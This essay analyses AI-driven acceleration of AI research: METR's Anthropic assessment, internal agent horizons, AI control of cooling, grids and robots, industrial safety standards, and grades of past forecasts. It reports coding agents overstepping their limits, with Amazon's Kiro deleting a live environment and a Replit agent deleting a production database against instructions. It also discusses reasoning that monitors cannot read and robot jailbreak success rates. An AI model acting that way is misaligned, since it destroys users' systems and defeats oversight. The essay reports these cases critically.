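From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up this work at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and went through internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

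METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on this index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

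| Estimate | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Bot Mutiny summarises METR's two explanations for the awkward 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do. Gaining twice as many index points a year also doesn't necessarily mean improving twice as much.

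The acceleration is easier to see with access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and then continued at the old rate. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend. Many forecasters had expected less acceleration, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

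### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic began using large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning around then.

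A small experiment gives cleaner evidence of cause and effect. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two models rather than AI with no AI, so the total benefit of AI could well be larger. It also covered only one task, and METR had already decided what participants should try to improve.

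If AI is speeding up AI research, step 2 becomes easier to believe, because progress would help produce more progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, though, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying the material could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible, since a detailed account of what made one company faster would help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public is therefore relying more on METR's judgement than on its data.

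Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. In a private version, which METR was allowed to read, Anthropic was less definite and called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

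### The share of research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Claude "led" this work under human supervision, so a person could still have chosen the project. Anthropic's own models rated who led the work, and those ratings may be unreliable. The percentage also doesn't measure how important the work was. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found in October that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

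Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's figures to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, and plausibly to near-full automation by the end of that year. The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Take just the two published values and treat February's as 1%:

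| Curve through the two points | Claude leads 50% | Claude leads 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | February 2027 | Late 2027 |
| S-curve that levels off at 100% | October 2026 | Early 2027 |

The last tenth of the work is probably a different kind of work from the first, because a company will hand over the tasks that AI does well before the ones it does badly. Both curves are based on the assumption that the two are the same kind.

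### Twelve minutes inside OpenAI

The data that least support the argument come from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported how the company's agents handle work that its employees actually give them. Google published comparable data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam used both sets of data to work out how long a task each company's agents could finish 80% of the time, and compared the results with what public tests would predict.

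To make the prediction, Naam first converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a time horizon, using the relationship between the two measures, because METR's chart doesn't cover every model. He then divides that horizon by the company's internal horizon. For the best model available on September 1, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

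| Benchmark for comparison, at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's horizon | Multiple of Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own model, converted from its index score | 33 | 41 |
| The best model on September 1, converted in the same way | 133 | 177 |
| The AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast | 111 | 114 |

The top row is the fairest test, because it compares the same model on public tests and at work.

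An 80% horizon of 12 minutes is consistent with another of OpenAI's figures, though it sounds too short for a company that says agents have transformed its research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In METR's formula, going from 80% success at 12 minutes to 46% at just under three hours means the log-odds of success fall by about 0.41 with each doubling of task length, the same slope Claude Opus 4.6 has on METR's tasks. The agents' 50% horizon would then be a little over two hours.

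If the internal horizon is 12 minutes, public tests predict that OpenAI's agents will succeed on 80% of tasks that take about six and a half hours. On the curve above, they succeed on about 34%. That is a big shortfall, but because the curve is so shallow, the gap between 80% and 34% describes it better than the factor of 33 does.

### Three replies to Naam

One of the three objections Naam discusses is that the index may be the wrong starting point. This objection has some force for the largest ratios. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that becomes about 8 hours by September, less than a third of Naam's 26.7 hours. Using 8 hours would cut the ratio from 133 to about 39, so most of the gap would remain.

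Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would be a poor guide to the best systems. Anthropic hasn't published figures detailed enough to rule this out, and Naam criticises it for that. But such a lead can't explain the factors of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's model with itself.

The best reply is that some of the tasks were impossible. An employee may ask an agent to fix a bug that is in another team's system, or to get a good result from an idea that doesn't work. Suppose 15% of tasks of every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With a slope of 0.41, this alone would make the 80% horizon about ten times shorter. To find out how much impossible tasks explain, OpenAI would have to give a sample of the same tasks to people, who would fail at the impossible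 ones too.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Real progress may be slower, or employees may have started to delegate harder work as the agents improved, which would hold the success rate down. The second explanation fits OpenAI's September report that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks.

All of this is compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic. A researcher who can hand over twenty 12-minute tasks a day saves up to four hours, as long as checking the results is quick. The modest version of the argument therefore holds: agents with short horizons can speed up research a great deal while people still do the planning. The internal horizons count much more strongly against the prediction that agents will run a research programme alone next year.

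### Designing tests and judging arguments

METR has tried to test judgement directly. For the November 2026 update to its capability measurements, Kinniment and colleagues included two kinds of task that no program can grade well.

In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers grade the design. To do well, the model must choose something worth measuring and anticipate how an agent might cheat. In the other, a model scores philosophical arguments. METR (2026) reports that it had already used a set of this kind, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

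Models scored the arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR's employees didn't consider any AI-designed evaluation useful. But it also reports that METR described newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar".

These two findings are compatible if the bar is competence, since a job applicant can write a competent proposal that the employer has no reason to carry out. But either finding can mislead when quoted alone. "Not one was useful" leaves out a year of clear improvement, and "above the bar" could make someone think METR now has an AI that designs its tests.

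The improvement is good news for step 3, because it suggests that judgement is improving too while mathematics advances quickly. But it is hard to say how fast judgement is improving. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Ratings from a few graders, on a scale that runs from below a bar to above it, aren't enough to estimate a doubling time.

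### Choosing what to work on

AI does more than follow instructions in mathematics. OpenAI's model invented an auxiliary equation without being told to, and a long proof requires many decisions about what to try next. But the model had a fixed target. If the equation had been a bad idea, the proof would have failed and the model could have tried something else.

A research director has no such target. When METR gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. After a mistake like that, an agent can run careful experiments for a month and improve its chosen measure by 30%, but produce nothing useful because the measure didn't matter. METR also thought it unlikely that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

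When results are easy to check, trying many ideas can partly replace judging which ones are good. OpenAI could attempt 4,000 problems without knowing which it could solve, but no company can do 4,000 full-size training runs to find the best idea, or test thousands of factories, product lines or mergers. The more each attempt costs, and the longer it takes to produce a clear result, the more a firm depends on picking well at the start. This is why it's risky to extrapolate from hundreds of new theorems to AI that directs research, let alone AI that runs a company.

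In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and they decide whether to expand, halt or release a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, also under human supervision, by March 2028.

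That arrangement may become hard to keep. OpenAI's researchers already run more experiments than they used to, and the people who decide which results to follow up may become the bottleneck. A company racing its competitors will then be tempted to let the agents choose some of the research directions too, probably before anyone knows whether the agents choose well.

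## AI in factories, data centres and power grids

A badly chosen experiment mostly wastes computing time, but a bad pump setting can overheat a hall full of servers, and a bad switching order can black out a city. Operators have still let software control such equipment for decades, so step 5 can seem to have gone furthest in infrastructure.

Most of that software is unrelated to language models. Oil refineries have used model predictive control since around 1980. In this method, a program uses equations describing the plant to predict how different valve settings would change temperatures and pressures over the next few hours, picks the best setting within fixed limits, and recalculates a minute or so later. On power grids, another program adjusts generators every few seconds to keep supply equal to demand. These specialised controllers read a fixed list of sensors and change a fixed list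 of settings.

A language model can read a maintenance report, write a repair plan or call a specialised controller as a tool. But it is slower than such a controller and far harder to test, so decades of success with controllers are weak evidence of how well language models would perform.

### Google's cooling system

Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known case of a company handing equipment over to AI. Pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry heat away from the servers, and the best setting for each depends on the weather, the load and the other settings. In 2016 Google and DeepMind built neural networks that recommended settings to human operators. MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge* reports that the networks cut the energy needed for cooling by 40%, equivalent to a 15% reduction in overall PUE.

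PUE is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its servers use. The 15% must refer to the part above 1, because Google's average PUE was about 1.12, and taking 15% off the whole figure would put it below 1, which is impossible. If the servers use 100 units of energy and everything else uses 12, taking 15% off the 12 saves 1.8 units, or 1.6% of the total. That saving is worth a lot to Google, but it is much smaller than "40%" suggests.

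Gasparik, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (August 2018) that the AI now controlled the cooling directly. Google made the change after feedback from the people who ran the data centres day to day, according to ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI*.

Cooling Post, a trade news site, reports that every five minutes the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors, and its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It chooses the combination that should use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checks the chosen actions before carrying them out. ITOps Times reports eight safety mechanisms in all, and ITPro notes that a person can take over if an action looks too risky. Without the AI, the local system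 can still run the cooling by its ordinary rules, but less efficiently.

The autonomous version saved 12% at first and about 30% after nine months, as it collected more training data. At one decision every five minutes, it could make about 79,000 decisions in nine months, while the toy buyer can learn from at most one Christmas in that time. Google's AI also had a single goal and limits that engineers already understood. This is good evidence that companies will hand over a narrow job of that kind to AI, but much weaker evidence that they will let it run a whole data centre, since Google's AI never had to decide where to build one or whose servers to switch off in a heatwave.

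### Language models in the control room

Grid operators have given language models much less authority. In 2025 California's grid operator, CAISO, announced a pilot of Genie, a generative AI product from the software company OATI. It was first used to summarise the relevant parts of equipment outage reports, which engineers had done by hand. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, began working with Google the same year on tools to speed up new power plants' applications to connect to the grid. In both projects the AI works on documents, and people decide what to connect or disconnect. A bad summary could mislead them, but they have time to check it.

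An agent has more freedom in computing systems, because it can repair them with the same typed commands an engineer would use. In ITBench, a test IBM published in 2025, researchers break a simulated cloud application, and the agent has to find the fault in the logs and fix it. Agents resolved fewer than 15% of the scenarios. In OpenRCA, another test from that period, the best model found the cause of about 11% of 335 software failures. Both tests used models from 2024, and coding agents have improved so much since that these scores are mainly useful as a baseline.

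Even a high score on such a test doesn't show how much damage an agent does when it fails. An agent that tries to repair the wrong component may break it, which is worse than failing to find the fault. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, had played a part in a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying the engineer involved had broader access than intended.

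Both accounts can be true. Narrower access rights would have stopped the agent, but most engineers with the same rights would have hesitated before deleting a live system.

Limiting an agent's permissions is a stronger safeguard than telling it to be careful. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, despite instructions to change nothing. Instructions are only part of the text a model reads, and it may not follow them. Limits on permissions hold whatever the model decides, as the spending caps did in the Beer Game.

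### Brackets at Mercedes-Benz

Factories add the difficulty of physically handling parts. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial of the model on Mercedes production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers. Another model tracked the workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

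The robots succeeded 96% of the time in what the companies call a proof of concept. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Google didn't disclose the number of trials, how long they took or the pace of the line. The true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80% if the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, but is probably between 94% and 98% if they succeeded in 960 of 1,000.

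It also matters whether the 96% refers to single brackets or full containers. Suppose each container needs ten brackets and errors are independent. If the 96% refers to single brackets, the robot fills only 66% of containers without a mistake. If it refers to full containers, the robot places 99.6% of brackets correctly. At one bracket a minute, it would make a mistake about every 25 minutes in the first case and about every four hours in the second. A worker can fix a dropped bracket in seconds, so a plant might accept either rate, but it wouldn't accept them from a robot that lifts engines over people's heads.

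Robots can practise in simulation, where they get the frequent feedback that managers lack. The Next Web (2026) reports that the London company Humanoid trained its wheeled robot in a virtual environment before trying it out at Siemens' factory in Erlangen. The companies say this cut prototype development from the usual 18 to 24 months to about seven.

### General models with robot bodies

General-purpose language models are also quickly getting better at controlling robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only its own notes and code. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting, to test whether it could apply what it had learned in an unfamiliar place. On the company's earlier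 test, which used physical robot arms, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The company is already adding harder tasks.

Progress with real robots has been fast too. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), another Chinese report, covers a test by the robotics company XDOF in which a two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of trials, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier trials.

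Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five older robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. If the recent pace holds, Playground expects the best system to complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, at about $12 per task.

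That forecast extrapolates twelve months ahead from three months of data, so it needs more caution than most. Price is also a limit, because a $12 attempt saves money only on jobs that would take a $30-an-hour worker more than 24 minutes, and few jobs on a production line take that long.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) helps explain these improvements by varying how much of the movement the model has to control. Models commanded a robot's motors directly, wrote control programs, or gave orders to a pretrained controller that handled the movements. When models directed a robotic arm's every move in simulated kitchen tasks, the best finished only 5.5% of them. Models did much better with a pretrained controller, but the two together usually did worse than the controller alone, because the model sometimes overruled good actions. The strongest models did help on tasks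 that the controller couldn't do by itself.

Speed is one reason for this division of labour. Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produced only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers had to pause the simulation while each model worked out its next command. Power grids also need fast responses. A protective relay, the device that detects a short circuit on a power line, typically has the line disconnected in about a tenth of a second. *Robot-Use Agents* predicts that later systems will overcome the delays, but warns that language models may for now be less reliable than established robotic systems, especially in safety-critical tasks.

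### The robot dog

Anthropic repeated a robot experiment after ten months, which allows a rare before-and-after comparison. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first run, in August 2025, when eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams and programmed four-legged robots to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Claude Opus 4.1 failed when it tried the task alone, because it couldn't work out how to connect to the robot.

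In the second round, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 made three attempts without human help, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, approved commands and told the model when to go on to the next task (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026, *Project Fetch*).

| | Time for the four tasks that both teams finished | Time for all five tasks | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Didn't finish | 1,136 |
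| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 264 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds | 1,045 |

Anthropic hadn't made a concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills, so general progress carried over to a new field, which is evidence for step 3. But the five tasks, such as connecting to the camera and writing a program to detect the ball, are mostly software work. Opus 4.7 couldn't fetch the ball. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but it controlled the ball poorly. After some practice, people with a hand controller nudged the ball home by watching where it rolled and correcting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do so with more time and better supporting software.

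### Failures per hour

Nearly all the trends in this field track how hard a task AI can complete at a fixed success rate. For a chemical plant, the important measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour of operation, even though the task itself may be trivial. An emergency shutdown system only has to close a valve when pressure crosses a set limit, but it has to be ready to do so for decades.

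The international standard IEC 61508 sets limits for such safety functions, in four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that operate continuously, or that have to act more than once a year, the limits are:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At most one failure per |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
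| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |

The last column gives the average time between failures for a function that only just meets its level.

An agent that succeeds at half of all 40-hour tasks, about the level of GPT-6 Astra, falls far short of every level in this table. On Ord's original assumption of a constant failure rate, it fails about 0.017 times per hour of human work, or once every 58 hours. That is roughly 1,700 times the upper limit for SIL 1, so the agent would miss SIL 1 even if only one failure in a thousand were dangerous.

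The failure rate halves whenever the time horizon doubles, so the agent would need another 10.8 doublings to reach SIL 1 and 17.4 to reach SIL 3. These would take about three and five years respectively if horizons double every 3.6 months, or about six and ten years if they double every 7 months. These estimates are very rough, because an hour of human work isn't an hour of plant operation, and the constant failure rate fits later data poorly. But even if the fastest trend holds, closing the gap would take years.

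Proving that an AI system had closed the gap would be even harder. If a system runs for T hours without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/T per hour, with 95% confidence. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI controller, trained by reinforcement learning, run a distillation column in a chemical plant for 35 days. Even if those 840 hours were flawless, they would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 280 hours. To show that a system meets SIL 3, a company would have to run it for about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years, without a dangerous failure.

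Engineers avoid this wait by building safety functions from simple parts with known failure rates and calculating the rate for the whole, but nobody can do that for a language model. Running a thousand copies side by side would cut the wait to 3.4 years, but developers release new models every few months, and a new model isn't better at everything. In Berman and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.7 scored 3% on a task that required finding a way around invisible walls, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 15%.

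### A proven safety system behind a fallible planner

The usual reply, and a strong one, is that the AI doesn't have to meet these limits itself. If a language model chooses the temperature and flow in a reactor, a separate device with its own sensor can shut off the heat if the pressure exceeds 10 bar. The device doesn't depend on the quality of the model's plan. Google's cooling system works on a similar principle, with local controls checking what the AI proposes. AI could therefore run a great deal of equipment long before anyone can certify a language model.

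A factory robot controlled by AI needs a separate, proven safety system. Google DeepMind's robot models can detect people who enter the robot's working area and should then stop the robot, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory would still need a certified scanner that cuts the robot's power.

The risk of an accident also depends on how often the planner relies on the safety system. Suppose the safety device fails on one in 1,000 occasions when the plant needs it. If the plant goes over the pressure limit once a year, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If a careless planner pushes it over the limit every week, an accident happens about once in 19 years with the same device. Plant owners should therefore count near misses and treat a rise in shutdowns as a fault in the planner, even when every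 shutdown works.

The safety system doesn't protect against errors that stay within its limits. A planner can ruin a batch of medicine, wear out a pump or order the wrong steel without the pressure going near 10 bar. These errors matter most for the argument about management. Shutdown devices also don't protect against dangers that their designers didn't foresee.

A reactor can usually stop safely, but shutting down a power grid can itself be a disaster. During the blackout of August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, relays disconnected overloaded lines to protect them. The power then shifted to other lines and overloaded those, so relays that were working correctly helped the blackout spread. An AI planner that runs a grid too close to its limits could cause the same kind of cascade even if every relay worked correctly.

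Failure rates per hour also cover only accidents, whereas an attacker can keep trying. 凤凰网科技 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the disguised harmful requests in a Google test for robots, up from 82% for an earlier model. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. A separate safety system limits the damage, as long as the planner cannot change it. In 2017 attackers used the Triton malware to get into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

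## How earlier forecasts by extrapolation turned out

Playground's forecast for robots can't be checked for another year, but many older forecasts of AI progress already can be. They test step 2 directly, because each one extended a past trend. A few also test step 5, because they depended on how fast people would adopt AI.

### Forecasts that were too low

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast what METR's longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was then about 5 hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. At that pace, the record would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the faster pace of recent months was real, and gave a 60% chance that the figure would fall between about 15 and 40 hours.

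In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. A steady climb from 5 hours to the forecast 24 would not have reached that level until early July. Opus 4.6 also solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. In March Cotra dropped the forecast as much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

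That second guess may turn out too high, as can easily happen when a forecaster reacts to one surprising model. In November GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a work week, at the top of Cotra's first range and less than half of the new figure. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then and gave no number for Claude Mythos 5.2.

Cotra also doubts that horizons will mean much beyond a few weeks of work. One person has to debug a failing test from start to finish, but a team can split a six-month project into parts. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers and divide projects of any size among the rest. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project that cleanly could itself be a two-month task.

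A forecast was further off for questions that a model must answer without writing out any reasoning. This ability matters for step 4 because people who monitor agents often read the written reasoning to catch bad plans. *Think Fast*, which used data up to April 2026, gave a median forecast that models could pass a 7-minute horizon on such questions by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The same researchers tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, so Astra may already be at the level they expected for 2030.

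The estimate depends heavily on assumed failures, though. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few real failures to show where its limit lies. A plain fit to the short-answer benchmarks gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten invented benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, and got 19 minutes. Adding only one invented benchmark gives more than an hour. On the 16 real benchmarks that could still measure Astra, the typical horizon was only 2 to 3 minutes, but that figure is too low because it leaves out everything Astra had mastered. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, so it certainly improved, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

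### Radiologists

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals are still hiring radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more of them than in 2016.

Hinton was largely right about the trend, since AI did learn to read many kinds of scan about as well as specialists. But radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses, and the trend Hinton extended included none of this work. Cheaper readings can also lead doctors to order more scans. Someone who predicts the end of human supply-chain managers because AI is good at forecasting demand could be making the same mistake.

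### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company that automates its own coding and then reaches superintelligence, all during 2027. It includes numbers for specific dates so that people can check them. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, has since graded it twice, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and in an August update.

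| Item | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start on its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| AI agents in 2025 | Impressive but unreliable | Broadly correct |
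| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Public attention to AI, in one survey | Rises | Hardly changed |

The coding score was the clearest early miss. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was either on schedule or about a third slower than predicted, depending on the curve used for comparison. It ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the project's underlying model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on a graph that the project had published with an error.

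In February the project estimated that overall progress on its quantitative predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging all 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the project averaged across categories instead. At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would take 32, and the scenario's final year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

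The August update gives a better grade, 70–90%, but the two grades aren't directly comparable because the project had by then removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 coding score. Removing expired predictions makes sense for tracking the current pace, but quoting only the later grade leaves out the worst benchmark miss.

### How the authors' dates moved

The scenario's forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but their medians were somewhat later. People often remember the scenario as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. During 2025 the forecasters moved their dates later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, then moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

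The largest change came on November 10, 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could only have one or the other. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. This includes management, so their forecast covers step 3 as well as step 2.

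Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is five months ahead of the scenario on this one measure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4%.

They are right to move their dates after such a surprise, but it is less clear how far they should move them. The measurement strongly contradicts the model, but METR was unsure how large the speed-up was and how much of it AI had caused, so either the measurement or the model could be wrong.

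Lifland and colleagues also report that several simple extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Similar agreement had already misled them. In August, three methods gave similar dates for the automation of coding, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence, but three months later the whole group moved its forecasts. Methods that share data, or whose inputs the same people chose, can agree and still all be wrong. Several of the November methods use figures from Anthropic, and nearly all the evidence comes from coding and AI research, so it is weak evidence of how soon AI could manage a supplier.

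### Erdil's case for reasoning from difficulty

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do at some basic level, but badly for tasks it can't yet do. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omitted programming, mathematics and answering questions about a text. Anyone who extrapolated from it would have predicted better versions of the same abilities and missed most of what mattered in 2025.

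Erdil finds this mistake in economics too. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, AI can affect 20% of tasks and is worth using for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. It cuts the cost of those tasks by about 15%, which raises productivity on them by 17.6%, and 4.6% of 17.6% is about 0.8%. Erdil calls this a reasonable estimate for slightly better chatbots, but it leaves out every task that AI learns to do in those ten years.

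Erdil instead asks what a task requires. The human brain is proof that about 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough for any mental task a person can do, and that about 10²⁴ operations are enough to learn it by the age of 30. In 2025, developers already had that much computing power and, on most tasks, as much data as a person gets in a lifetime, but they lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

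Erdil estimates when they might find one from the total computing power the search could take. This ranges from what developers had already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, to 10⁴⁵, a physical limit on the computation evolution could have used. Erdil spreads the chances evenly over the 15 factors of ten in between. If the total developers have used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the 15, which gives a 20% chance. Erdil halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, but thinks the true figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

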